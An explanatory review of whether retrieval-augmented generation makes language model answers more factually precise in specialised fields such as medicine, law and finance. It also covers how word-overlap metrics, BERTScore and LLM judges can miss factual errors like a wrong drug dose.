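# Does retrieval make language model answers more factually precise in specialised domains without changing general quality scores?

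## What retrieval adds to an answer, and what is being measured

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model documents to work from. When a user asks a question, software searches a collection of documents (the corpus) for a few relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, the text the model processes before it writes. Without those passages, the same model (the base model) has only what training stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Developers use RAG in fields such as medicine, law and finance because answers there often have to match a particular text.

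Whether retrieval makes answers in specialised fields more factually precise without changing general quality scores is two questions. The first is whether retrieval increases the share of statements in an answer that are true. The second is whether general scores, which may reflect readability or a user's overall preference, stay the same when it does. A system that gets more facts right may write less well, or it may write just as well but leave out much of what the reader needed. Researchers also measure both factual precision and general quality in several ways, so two studies can report opposite results without contradicting each other.

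### From document to answer

*A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) describes one complete pipeline in enough detail to follow step by step. Its corpus was a single document, the 156-page German clinical guideline on oral cavity cancer. A surgeon might ask, for example, when the guideline recommends removing neck lymph nodes from a patient with a small tumour.

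The software does much of the work before anyone asks a question. It cuts the guideline into passages of about 400 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Neighbouring passages share 64 tokens, so that a recommendation on the boundary is less likely to lose its context. An embedding model then turns each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One index stores the embeddings, and a second records which words occur in which passage, for an older keyword method called BM25.

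The surgeon's question goes through the same embedding model, and the software looks for the passages whose embeddings point in the most similar direction, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Biomedicine* that medical systems often combine the two because embeddings can connect "cancer" with "neoplasm", while keyword search is better at exact technical terms. Vollmer and colleagues merged the two rankings by giving each passage 1/(60 + rank) for its place in each list and adding the two amounts. A passage ranked first in one list and third in the other scores 1/61 + 1/63, or about 0.032, while a passage ranked first in one list and missing from the other scores about 0.016.

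Another model, the reranker, then scores each of the top 20 passages by processing it together with the question. This is slower than comparing precomputed embeddings, so it makes sense only on a short list. The five best passages go into the prompt, and the language model writes its answer. In He and colleagues' notation, a retriever *R(q, K)* takes the question *q* and the knowledge source *K* and returns documents *D*, a reranker *S(q, D)* returns a reordered selection *D′*, and the model generates the answer *G(q, D′)*.

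Any of these steps can fail. Vollmer and colleagues checked the five passages against the guideline references in their gold answers (reference answers that experts write or approve) and found a recall of 92%, which is good but leaves some questions without the right page. In the last step, the model can also ignore the passages it receives. Newer "agentic" systems, which Igbekele and Daramola (2026) discuss in *Characterising and Analysing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Techniques*, let the model do some of the steps, such as routing a question or evaluating a draft. The basic sequence is still to search first and then write.

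The name and the design date from 2020. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, connected a search component to BART, a language model with 400 million weights, and split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. They trained the model and the part of the search that encodes questions together. Since nobody told the system which passage was the right one, they summed over the candidates:

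*p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)*

Here *x* is the question, *y* is the answer and *z* ranges over the top passages, so each passage contributes in proportion to its relevance score from the search component. Vollmer and colleagues' pipeline, like most current ones, skips this joint training and pastes passages into the prompt of an already trained model.

Human evaluators compared 452 pairs of outputs on a quiz-writing task and found the retrieval version more factual in 42.7% of pairs and plain BART more factual in 7.1%. In a smaller but more telling experiment in the same paper, Lewis and colleagues asked the system who held each of 82 political offices that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018, swapping only the Wikipedia index. The system got 70% and 68% right with the index from the matching year, but 12% and 4% with the wrong year's index. Because the answers followed the documents,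 retrieval can keep them current, but its main hazard is that outdated documents can make them wrong.

### Precision, correctness and faithfulness

Judging a whole answer as true or false is too coarse. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) examined biographies written by language models and found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. It therefore split each biography into claims, short statements with one piece of information each, and checked every claim against Wikipedia. Factual precision is the share of claims that are correct. ChatGPT averaged 58%. PerplexityAI, which had a search engine, averaged 71%, though it could have scored 100% by copying the right Wikipedia page.

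Studies differ in how they decide whether a claim is correct. Min and colleagues count a claim as correct if a trusted knowledge source supports it, and they note that precision is relative to that source. Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGChecker*, compare each claim with a gold answer, and *Metadata-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Question Answering* (2025) uses their method for questions about finance. Under this method, a true statement that the gold answer omits counts as an error. This may slightly favour retrieval, because gold answers often come from the document that the system searches, as they did in Vollmer and colleagues' study. The comparison is therefore a better test of whether an answer matches the guideline than of whether it is true.

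Correctness usually means that the answer as a whole agrees with a reference answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Reliable Interpretation of Radio Regulations* (2025) measures it as the share of multiple-choice questions that the system gets right. Vollmer and colleagues had surgeons grade accuracy from 1 to 5. An answer can score well on either measure and still contain a false claim alongside the correct one.

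Faithfulness is the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved passages support. It compares the answer only with those passages, so a faithful answer can still be incorrect. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of question answering over company documents, distinguishes faithfulness from correctness for this reason.

The simplest case is an outdated document. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". Both versions are in the corpus, and their embeddings are almost equally close to the question, so the search cannot reliably rank the new one higher. If the old version reaches the prompt and the model answers "30 days", the answer has a faithfulness of 1 and a factual precision of 0.

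Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, measured how often an outdated document makes a model wrong when it would otherwise have been right. They collected 317 reversed positions in medicine, law, software and platform policy, each with an official source for the old and the new position. One is the routine use of beta-blockers after a heart attack in patients whose hearts still pump normally, which was once standard advice and has since been withdrawn or narrowed. They counted only questions that a model answered correctly without any document. A single outdated document overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers.

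Such figures depend in good part on how the prompt is worded. In a controlled comparison by Ahmed and colleagues, an outdated document under a neutral header overturned 30% of correct answers from a Llama model and 37% from a Qwen model. Adding an instruction to follow the document raised these rates to 66% and 75%. Current documents corrected 97–100% of the medical answers that six open models had got wrong on their own, and made no correct answer wrong. The models followed the document in both cases, whether it was outdated or current.

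Whether an error copied from an old document counts as a "hallucination" depends on the definition. Ru and colleagues use the word only for incorrect claims that no retrieved passage supports, and classify incorrect claims that a passage does support under "noise sensitivity". Vollmer and colleagues count any fabrication, or any claim that contradicts the gold answer or established medical knowledge. The "30 days" answer is therefore a hallucination by Vollmer and colleagues' definition but not by Ru and colleagues'. Under the latter, a system could have a hallucination rate of zero and still repeat every error in its corpus.

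### What precision leaves out

A model can raise its factual precision by abstaining often or stating fewer facts, as Min and colleagues acknowledge about their own score. Precision does not measure completeness, also called factual recall, which is the share of the facts needed for a good answer that the response includes.

Suppose a base model gives an answer with 20 claims, 15 of them correct. With retrieval, the same model makes 10 claims, 9 of them correct. In this example, a full answer needs 18 facts, and every correct claim is one of them.

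| | Base answer | Answer with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 20 | 10 |
| Correct claims | 15 | 9 |
| False claims | 5 | 1 |
| Factual precision | 15/20 = 0.75 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| Completeness | 15/18 = 0.83 | 9/18 = 0.50 |
| Combined score (F1) | 0.79 | 0.64 |

The last row is the harmonic mean of precision and completeness, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which *FactCorrector* (2026) sets out for long answers. Retrieval removed four of the five false claims, but it also left out six facts, and the combined score went down. Which answer is better depends on the use. A doctor who will act on each line might well prefer the short answer, while someone who wants a full list of contraindications should prefer the longer one.

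The numbers in the table are invented, but the shortening is realistic. In Vollmer and colleagues' experiment, the average answer was 484 words without retrieval and 264 with it, and the retrieval answer was longer in only 4% of pairs. A shorter answer doesn't necessarily leave out needed facts, since the lost words may have been padding. A retrieval answer with 16 claims, 15 of them correct, would have been more precise than the base answer in the table and no less complete.

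Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) studied the trade-off between precision and completeness across six models. For each question, *Beyond Precision* compiled reference facts from retrieved evidence and checked how many of them an answer covered. On one set of prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote 8.1 claims per reference fact and had the highest completeness (44.4%) but the lowest precision (28.6%). GPT-4o-mini wrote 5.2 claims per fact and had nearly the same completeness (42.6%) with the highest precision (38.6%). So very long answers tend to lose precision as they gain completeness, but the trade-off does not always hold. The paper also proposes a version of completeness that weights each fact by its importance, since omitting a dose matters more than omitting an approval date.

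### General quality scores

A general quality score is any score not designed to check facts in a particular field. Examples include text-overlap metrics, overall grades from an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's answer), clarity ratings and user preference votes. Among the text-overlap metrics, ROUGE and BLEU compare an answer with a reference answer word by word, while BERTScore compares their embeddings. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing company systems, points out that similarity to a reference text cannot show whether a response rests on the right evidence.

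Some of these scores partly measure factual accuracy. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026) includes a "usefulness" metric that combines several criteria into one number. If such a score stays the same after a system gains retrieval, accuracy may have risen while something else fell by the same amount. A separate clarity rating, such as the one surgeons gave in Vollmer and colleagues' study, is easier to interpret.

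A difference that is not statistically significant does not show that retrieval leaves general quality scores unchanged, because the study may have been too small to detect a change. To show that two scores are practically the same, researchers need an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference is smaller than a margin they fixed in advance. In a side comparison, Vollmer and colleagues tested two retrieval systems that both ran on GPT-5. The accuracy grades were 4.48 and 4.58 out of 5, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference from −0.41 to +0.21. They had set no margin, and they wrote that a modest difference in either direction remained possible.

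### What makes a domain specialised

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a benchmark of little-known facts, reports that the leading models increasingly give the same standard answers to common factual questions. Retrieval has little left to add on those questions. Specialised fields have more rare facts, and models invent most when asked about rare facts. *PhantomBench* (2026) describes this tendency as a well-established finding and singles out healthcare and law, where unusual terms are common and users often lack the expertise to notice an invention. In the biographies Min and colleagues tested, ChatGPT's factual precision fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Search only partly solved the problem, since the precision of PerplexityAI, which uses a search engine, also halved as the people became more obscure.

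Answering without documents is riskier still when a question involves exact figures or recent rules. A roughly correct answer is wrong when the question asks for a radio frequency limit or the strength of a clinical recommendation. Ahmed and colleagues tested twelve models on medical reversals without giving them any documents. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered all the questions about long-settled reversals and 87% of those about recent ones, while GPT-4o's score fell from 100% to 76%. The two sets contained different questions, so the recent ones may also have been harder for other reasons.

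Developers could instead fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the field's documents. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026), the fine-tuned model reached 80% accuracy on questions that resembled its training data but recalled nothing about newly introduced entities with uncommon names.

The best-known research on retrieval mostly falls outside specialised domains. Brown, Roman and Devereux (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, sorted 128 highly cited studies by their main domain. General knowledge-intensive tasks and open-domain question answering made up 43%. Medicine accounted for about 9%, biomedicine for 4%, finance for under 2%, and legal question answering for a single study.

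A base model can't answer a question about one company's security policy, the kind of question in *Orbit AI*, unless the policy was in its training data, so a model with retrieval will almost always do better on private documents. Improving on the base model is harder in fields like medicine and law, where it has already been trained on a great deal of published text and a retrieved passage can correct it, repeat what it already knows or mislead it.

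## When retrieved passages should make an answer more accurate

Retrieval raises accuracy when the passages that correct a model outweigh the ones that mislead it. A short formula, meant only as an illustration, shows what this balance depends on:

*gain = s·a + (1 − s)·d − b*

The base model answers a share *b* of the questions correctly. The retrieved passages contain the answer to a share *s* of the questions. With retrieval, the model correctly answers a share *a* of those questions and a share *d* of the rest. Its accuracy with retrieval is therefore *sa* + (1 − *s*)*d*, and the gain from retrieval is *sa* + (1 − *s*)*d* − *b*.

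Suppose a small model answers questions about a building code and can retrieve passages from the code itself, while a leading model answers textbook pharmacology questions and can retrieve passages only from one hospital's internal memos. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | Small model, building code | Leading model, hospital memos |
|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy (*b*) | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Share of questions with the answer in the passages (*s*) | 0.90 | 0.30 |
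| Accuracy when the passages contain the answer (*a*) | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Accuracy when they do not (*d*) | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with retrieval | 0.873 | 0.880 |
| Gain | +0.323 | −0.020 |

The small model gains 32 points and the leading model loses 2, although they end up almost equally accurate. The reason is easier to see after rearranging the formula:

*gain = s(a − b) − (1 − s)(b − d)*

Retrieval raises the model's accuracy by *a − b* when the search succeeds and lowers it by *b − d* when the search fails. For the leading model, useful memos add 0.3 × 0.05, or 1.5 points, and useless ones subtract 0.7 × 0.05, or 3.5 points.

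Setting the gain to zero gives the break-even point, the value of *s* above which retrieval pays:

*s = (b − d)/(a − d)*

The leading model's break-even point is 0.05/0.10, or 50%, so retrieval improves its accuracy only if the search finds the answer to more than half the questions. The small model breaks even at 0.10/0.47, or about 21%. If *b* is higher than *a*, the break-even point is above 1 and no search is good enough for retrieval to help. If useless passages do no harm, so that *d* is at least *b*, retrieval can't lower accuracy as long as *a* is higher than *d*.

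*RARE* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes an ideal system. If the model knows the answer without documents, the system should answer correctly whatever passages it receives. If the model does not know the answer, the system should answer correctly when the passages contain it and decline otherwise. In the formula, such a system has *a* = 1 and *d* = *b*, provided the search succeeds equally often on questions the model knows and questions it doesn't. The gain is then *s*(1 − *b*), or 40.5 points for the small model and 3 for the leading one. Weaker models tend to gain more partly because they have more errors to correct.

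The formula uses one base accuracy for all questions, but the questions on which a search fails are probably harder than average, and the base model would do worse on them too. So a *d* below *b* does not prove that the passages misled the model. Showing that requires comparing answers to the same questions with and without the passages. The formula also counts declining to answer as not correct, so it predicts accuracy per question, which can move differently from factual precision.

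### When the search does not deliver the answer

Sometimes no document in the corpus contains the fact, as when a hospital's memos never mention a drug's half-life. At other times the fact is in the corpus but the search misses it, perhaps because the question uses a brand name and the document a chemical one, or because a table lost its heading when the software cut the text into passages. Both failures lower *s*. Better search can fix the second, but the first can only be fixed by adding documents that contain the fact.

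Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured something close to *s* in *Sufficient Context*. They call retrieved passages sufficient if they contain the information needed for a definite answer. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label passages as sufficient or not, and its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult examples. The passages were sufficient for 77% of questions in FreshQA, a set about changing facts that comes with hand-picked web pages, but for only about 45% in HotpotQA and Musique, where many questions require combining several facts.

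These percentages probably overstate *s*, because passages count as sufficient if they support a plausible answer, even a wrong one. An outdated policy that gives "30 days" counts as sufficient, but in the formula it belongs with the passages that lack the answer.

Searches still fail in newer systems. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* reports that failed retrieval was the most common cause of error, at 38.8%, in a test of models that search the web, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. Experts have measured the same weakness in medical systems.

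An experiment that changes only the search method gives a better idea of how much *s* matters. Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, gave two small models, Falcon3 10B and Llama 3.1 8B, five Wikipedia passages per question, found with either keyword search (BM25) or embedding search. One of their scores estimates how likely the model's answer is to follow from the gold answer. On NQ-Open, a set of general factual questions, Falcon scored 0.31 without passages, 0.39 with keyword search and 0.54 with embedding search.

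Llama's score of 0.44 fell to 0.33 with keyword search but rose to 0.50 with embedding search on the same corpus. I would not rely on the drop alone.

 Two other scores, which measure how similar the answer is to the gold answer, rose slightly for Llama even with keyword search.

### Passages that lack the answer

A passage on an unrelated subject may do little harm, but one about the right drug in the wrong age group is more dangerous because it contains a dose that looks like an answer. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* reports that on-topic sources with the wrong details were the second most common cause of error in its tests.

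Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 still answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the passages were insufficient. Often the model had learned the answer in training, or had a fair chance of guessing it because the question was yes-or-no. In other cases an incomplete passage contained a fact the model lacked and the model supplied the rest, so *d* can be higher than the base model's accuracy on the same questions. On the 115 difficult examples, where guessing and memory helped less, the five models they tested got only 8–23% right when the passages were insufficient.

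The same study found that models decline to answer less often when given retrieved passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without retrieval and 19% with it. Some of the additional answers were right, but a model given five pages on the topic may also answer when it should not.

Accuracy and factual precision can differ when the retrieved passages are insufficient. On the difficult examples with insufficient passages, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 10% of the questions correctly and 40% incorrectly, and declined the rest, so only about one in five of its answers was right. GPT-4o answered 23% correctly and 15% incorrectly, so about three in five of its answers were right. A system that declined all these questions would have been less accurate than either model, but it would have made no false statements.

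Joren and colleagues also report full before-and-after figures for a small model, Mistral 7B:

| | Correct | Declined | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musique, without retrieval | 6.6% | 29.8% | 63.6% |
| Musique, with retrieval | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| HotpotQA, without retrieval | 32.0% | 7.6% | 60.4% |
| HotpotQA, with retrieval | 46.6% | 9.2% | 44.2% |

On Musique, retrieval raised accuracy by 22 points but reduced incorrect answers by only 4, because most of the net gain came from questions the model had previously declined to answer. On HotpotQA, it raised accuracy by 15 points and reduced incorrect answers by 16. For a reader who cares mainly about avoiding false statements, retrieval would be much more useful on HotpotQA, despite the smaller gain in accuracy.

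Evidence from specialised fields supports this. Zeng and colleagues built 48,322 questions from about 400 documents on finance, economics and policy. They then altered either the questions, by adding typing errors and irrelevant remarks, or the passages, by rewording them or deleting the sentence with the answer. Changing the passages hurt performance more than changing the questions, across model sizes and designs, and some mid-sized models withstood the changes better than larger ones. The test is strict because, when the answer is deleted, a model must either already know it or say that the information is missing.

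### The right passage and a wrong answer

Even a perfect search leaves errors. With sufficient passages, the models that Joren and colleagues tested on the difficult examples got between 71% (Gemma 27B) and 86% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) right. GPT-4o's results can go straight into the formula. The passages were sufficient for 54.8% of the examples, and GPT-4o answered 82.5% of those correctly and 23.1% of the others:

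*0.548 × 0.825 + 0.452 × 0.231 ≈ 0.557*

Retrieval would therefore help GPT-4o on these examples if the model could correctly answer fewer than 56% of them without documents. That seems likely, since the researchers chose questions that depend on context, but a strong model could easily exceed 56% on familiar material.

A model given the right passage can still take its answer from a similar one next to it. *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval* (Sugue, 2026) reports a test of this by the AI company Seekr, which put 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements to Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. These statements look much the same from year to year but contain different figures.

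| What the model received | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct statement | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| The correct statement and similar ones from other years | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Whatever a search of all the statements returned (answered questions only) | 37.1% | 30.4% |

Adding the other years lowered Llama's score by 10 points and Qwen's by 5, a net loss of eight and four answers out of 80, although the correct statement was still in the prompt. If changed answers were equally likely to go either way, four changes would all go in the same direction one time in eight, and eight changes one time in 128, so Qwen's result could well be chance. This is also a company's own small test, on documents that are unusually easy to confuse.

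The search caused the much larger drop, and Sugue notes that most of it came from selecting the wrong record. If a statement from the wrong year always led to a wrong answer, and the models otherwise did as well as in the middle row, the search delivered the right statement for only about 44% of the questions Llama answered and 35% of those Qwen answered. These are rough estimates, but they suggest that a developer with such a corpus should fix the search first, for example by filtering on the year.

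Other work on financial documents found similar mix-ups. *Show Your Work* (2026) tested ten small open models on US companies' securities filings and classified 944 confident but wrong answers. In 30% of them, the model had found the right line but taken the figure from another period or column. Another 57% had the right digits at the wrong scale or in the wrong unit, such as thousands instead of millions. Only 13% concerned the wrong item. An automatic check of the quoted evidence cannot catch the first two kinds of error, which make up 87% of the total, because the quotation is genuine and contains the digits in the answer. *FinanceComplexQA* (2026) likewise describes systems that retrieve the right table but read the wrong row, or find the right company but the wrong period.

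A model can also fail to use the right passage. In *Reading Is Not Using*, Liu (2026) asked models for investment judgments about a company whose documents disclosed a risk. Liu kept the company information the same but increased the amount of unrelated text in the prompt from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. The models could still find the disclosure when asked for it directly, but its influence on their judgments shrank until it was indistinguishable from random variation. The same happened with more capable models, but it took more unrelated text. Restating the disclosure right next to the decision restored its influence.

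Liu studied judgments, not factual answers, so the result does not give a value for *a*, but it does suggest a drawback to adding more passages. Retrieving twenty passages instead of five may raise *s*, because the answer is more likely to be among them, but also lower *a*, because the model has more text to sift.

The last difficulty arises when a passage contradicts what the model learned in training. The models that Ahmed and colleagues tested usually followed the passage, whether it was right or wrong. A model that relied on its training instead would give wrong answers when the passage was right and its training was wrong. The standard that Zeng and colleagues set requires a model to keep a correct answer when the passage is wrong and to change a wrong answer when the passage is right. This is hard when the prompt contains nothing, such as a date or the name of the issuing body, that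 distinguishes a good passage from a bad one.

### Which questions gain

An average gain can hide many individual losses. Dado and colleagues compared answers with and without retrieval on 3,600 questions from each of three general question sets. For Falcon with embedding-free keyword search, the average gain was positive on all three, yet more than 30% of the HotpotQA questions got a worse answer with retrieval. They also calculated what a perfect selector would score if it always picked the better of the two answers. With GPT-4o as the judge of quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, the results allow a split of the net gain into its two parts:

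| | NQ-Open | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0.380 | 0.317 | 0.623 |
| Always retrieve | 0.477 | 0.525 | 0.764 |
| Better of the two answers | 0.558 | 0.587 | 0.821 |
| Gained where retrieval helped | 0.178 | 0.270 | 0.198 |
| Lost where retrieval hurt | 0.081 | 0.062 | 0.057 |
| Net gain | 0.097 | 0.208 | 0.141 |

On NQ-Open, the losses from harmful retrieval cancelled almost half of the gains from helpful retrieval. The true losses are probably somewhat smaller, because a judge's scores vary a little at random, and picking the higher of two scores makes some of that variation look like a loss.

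If a system could predict which questions retrieval would hurt, it could skip retrieval for them. Dado and colleagues found that the wording of the question is almost no help in predicting this. Predictors that used only the question and word statistics from the corpus had correlations with the actual gain of 0.14 at most, where 1 would be perfect prediction. A model trained on the question together with the retrieved passages reached about 0.5. The best predictor also used the finished answers with and without retrieval and reached 0.89 on one set, but producing those answers requires the retrieval that the system was meant to skip. These results fit the formula, since the gain on a question depends on what the model has already learned and on what the search returns, and word statistics are a poor guide to either.

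A compromise that needs less computation is to examine the model's internal state just before it writes. Under the GPT-4o judge, the best version of this method recovered about 30% of the loss from harmful retrieval on NQ-Open and TriviaQA, but only 8% on HotpotQA. All of these results come from models with 8 to 10 billion weights answering general questions from Wikipedia, so the gains and losses may differ in size with larger models or specialised documents.

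In earlier work, the popularity of a question's subject helped predict when retrieval would improve the answer. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) turned facts about people, places and works into questions and used Wikipedia page views to measure how popular each subject was. Models answered less accurately from memory when the subject was obscure, and retrieval helped most on those questions. Using retrieved text for less popular subjects and the model's memory for the rest improved results on the question set by up to 10% and reduced computing costs. Popularity works as a stand-in for *b* because training data contains more text about popular subjects.

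Rarity can lower *s* as well, since the open web has less information on obscure subjects. That may be why PerplexityAI's precision fell along with ChatGPT's in the biographies that Min and colleagues checked. A specialised corpus can avoid this problem. A clinical guideline or a radio regulation may make up a tiny part of a model's training data and still contain the answer to nearly every question its users ask. Retrieval has the most room to help in such cases, because *b* is low and *s* is high.

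## How quality scores are computed, and why they can miss factual change

Retrieval can correct many of a model's answers while barely changing the quality score a study reports, often because of how that score is computed. A made-up example sentence about a drug dose shows much of the problem.

### Scores that count matching words

Say a doctor asks how to prescribe a drug, and the gold answer has 20 words:

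*Adults with normal kidney function should take 5 mg of the drug once a day with food for two weeks.*

ROUGE measures how much of this wording turns up in the model's answer. It works with n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, describe the basic version as a recall:

*ROUGE-n = n-grams of the gold answer that also occur in the model's answer / all n-grams of the gold answer*

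ROUGE-1 counts matching single words and ROUGE-2 counts matching word pairs. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of the gold answer. Software often also reports precision, which divides the matches by the length of the model's answer, and an F1 score that combines the two. BLEU is a precision score that combines results for word sequences of several lengths, usually one to four words, and penalises very short answers.

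One answer repeats the gold answer but changes "5 mg" to "50 mg". Another is correct but uses different words: "An adult whose kidneys work normally needs 5 mg daily, taken at mealtimes, for a fortnight."

| | Tenfold overdose | Correct paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 19/20 = 0.95 | 4/20 = 0.20 |
| ROUGE-2 | 17/19 = 0.89 | 1/19 = 0.05 |
| ROUGE-L | 19/20 = 0.95 | 3/20 = 0.15 |

The overdose answer scores 95% because ROUGE-1 gives the dose the same weight as the word "the". The paraphrase shares only "5", "mg", "for" and "a" with the gold answer. Stripping word endings would add a few matches, such as "adult" and "adults", but the overdose answer would still score much higher.

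Zhang and colleagues designed BERTScore to deal with paraphrases. They give the example of a reference text that reads "people like foreign cars". BLEU prefers "people like visiting places abroad" to "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the latter means the same thing. BERTScore compares embeddings instead. A language model such as BERT turns each token of both texts into an embedding that depends on the words around it. For each token in the gold answer, the software finds the most similar token in the model's answer, and then it averages these similarities. Doing the same in the other direction gives the precision:

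*R = (1/|x|) Σᵢ maxⱼ (xᵢ · yⱼ)*

*P = (1/|y|) Σⱼ maxᵢ (xᵢ · yⱼ)*

*F = 2PR/(P + R)*

Here *xᵢ* and *yⱼ* are the token embeddings of the gold answer and the model's answer, and |*x*| and |*y*| are the numbers of tokens in those answers. The dot denotes cosine similarity.

The correct paraphrase should now do much better, since "daily" is close in meaning to "once a day". The overdose may do better too. Both "5" and "50" are numbers in front of "mg", so their embeddings are probably similar. If their similarity is 0.8 and every other word matches perfectly, the recall is (19 + 0.8)/20 = 0.99, which is more lenient than ROUGE. Zhang and colleagues offer an option that gives rare words more weight:

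*idf(w) = −log(share of reference texts that contain w)*

If this option made the dose count as much as five ordinary words, the overdose would still score (19 + 5 × 0.8)/24, or about 0.96.

BERTScore values can also be hard to interpret because, although a cosine can lie between −1 and 1, in practice the scores fall in a much narrower range. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest computing the average score *b* of a million pairs of random sentences and rescaling each result to (*R* − *b*)/(1 − *b*). If *b* were 0.85, for example, raw scores of 0.93 and 0.95 would become 0.53 and 0.67. Rescaling enlarges the random variation by the same factor as the difference, so it changes neither the ranking of two systems nor the statistical significance of the difference. But a reader who sees 0.93 and 0.95 in a table might conclude that nothing changed, when the difference is 13% of the range between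 random text and a perfect match.

Retrieval often changes the length of answers, which also affects their scores. In Vollmer and colleagues' experiment, answers averaged 484 words without retrieval and 264 with it. If a gold answer had 200 words, and 120 of them appeared in the long answer and 110 in the short one, ROUGE-1 recall would fall from 0.60 to 0.55 with retrieval, while precision would rise from 0.25 to 0.42 and F1 from 0.35 to 0.47. A study could thus report that retrieval made answers worse or much better, depending on which version of ROUGE it used, even if both answers contained the same facts.

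### LLM judges and rubrics

An LLM judge can detect a paraphrase and, at least in principle, a wrong dose. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) describe the usual forms, in which the judge either picks the better of two answers or grades a single answer. Researchers can add a reference answer to the prompt in either case.

In their prompt for grading a single answer, Zheng and colleagues instruct the judge to consider "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail", explain its assessment briefly and then give a rating from 1 to 10. Accuracy is one of six factors and the prompt assigns no weights, so we can't tell how many points the judge deducts for a false statement. The method became popular because it matches human preferences well. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than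 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But they measured agreement about which answer was better overall, mostly on general questions.

A multi-criterion rubric makes the weights explicit. Researchers list the criteria, for example accuracy, completeness, clarity, relevance and tone, and describe what each grade means. A person or an LLM judge then grades the answer on each criterion, and the overall score is a weighted average:

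*overall score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ*

Here, *s* stands for the grades and *w* for the weights, which add up to 1. If a paper publishes the grade for each criterion, readers can look up the accuracy grade. Many of the difficulties below arise when papers publish only the average.

Even with a rubric, a judge that has no gold answer or source document can only check a claim against what it learned in training. For specialised questions, this is the knowledge that retrieval is supposed to supplement. For this reason, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *KnowMT-Bench*, a set of questions on medicine, finance and law, consider LLM judges inadequate for rigorous fact-checking. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) gives an example in which a small model answered that Steve Carell voices a character in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*. The judge, a somewhat larger model of the same family,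 accepted this as "a well-documented fact". The actor was Johnny Depp, and the judge corrected itself once it had web search results.

A judge that sees only the answer can also miss the error when a retrieval system wrongly declines to answer, because the refusal looks prudent. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a retrieval system that was asked the typical price of building a second storey and replied that the retrieved passages did not allow an estimate. One of the passages gave a range of $100–$300 per square foot. The judge found nothing wrong in three separate runs when it received only the answer, but flagged the error when it received the passages.

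Some judges misgrade answers to questions they can solve themselves. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 about a shopper who spent $100, $90 and $90 on books, and it correctly gave a total of $280. When asked to judge two answers, $115 and $295, it wrote out the same three amounts but added them up to $295. Current models are unlikely to make this mistake, but giving the judge a reference answer is still useful. On ten maths questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases without a reference answer and in 3 of 20 with one.

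Reference answers can make an LLM judge less accurate when a question has several good answers. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test on Korean statutes, the judge tended to mark down answers that were more specific than a short official answer. It also passed generic answers that didn't name the responsible body, such as the Ministry of National Defense, while human graders penalised them. Kumar and colleagues report that a reference answer helped their judge on questions with a single answer, but made it worse at scoring news summaries when they added the reference to the source article. Long answers about a guideline or statute probably fall in between, because a detail such as a dose has to be exact but the explanation can vary.

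Other automatic scores leave facts out on purpose. The answer relevance score that Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, introduced works backwards from the answer. A language model reads the answer and writes several questions that it might be answering. An embedding model then compares these with the real question:

*answer relevance = (1/n) Σ sim(q, qᵢ)*

The real question is *q*, the *n* generated questions are *qᵢ*, and *sim* is the cosine similarity of their embeddings. "Take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" both produce a question about the dose, so they get the same score. Es and colleagues state that this score ignores factuality, but it often appears in tables next to scores that take factuality into account. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), every model had a high relevance score, between 0.73 and 0.82, but the correlation between relevance and correctness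 across individual answers was only 0.08.

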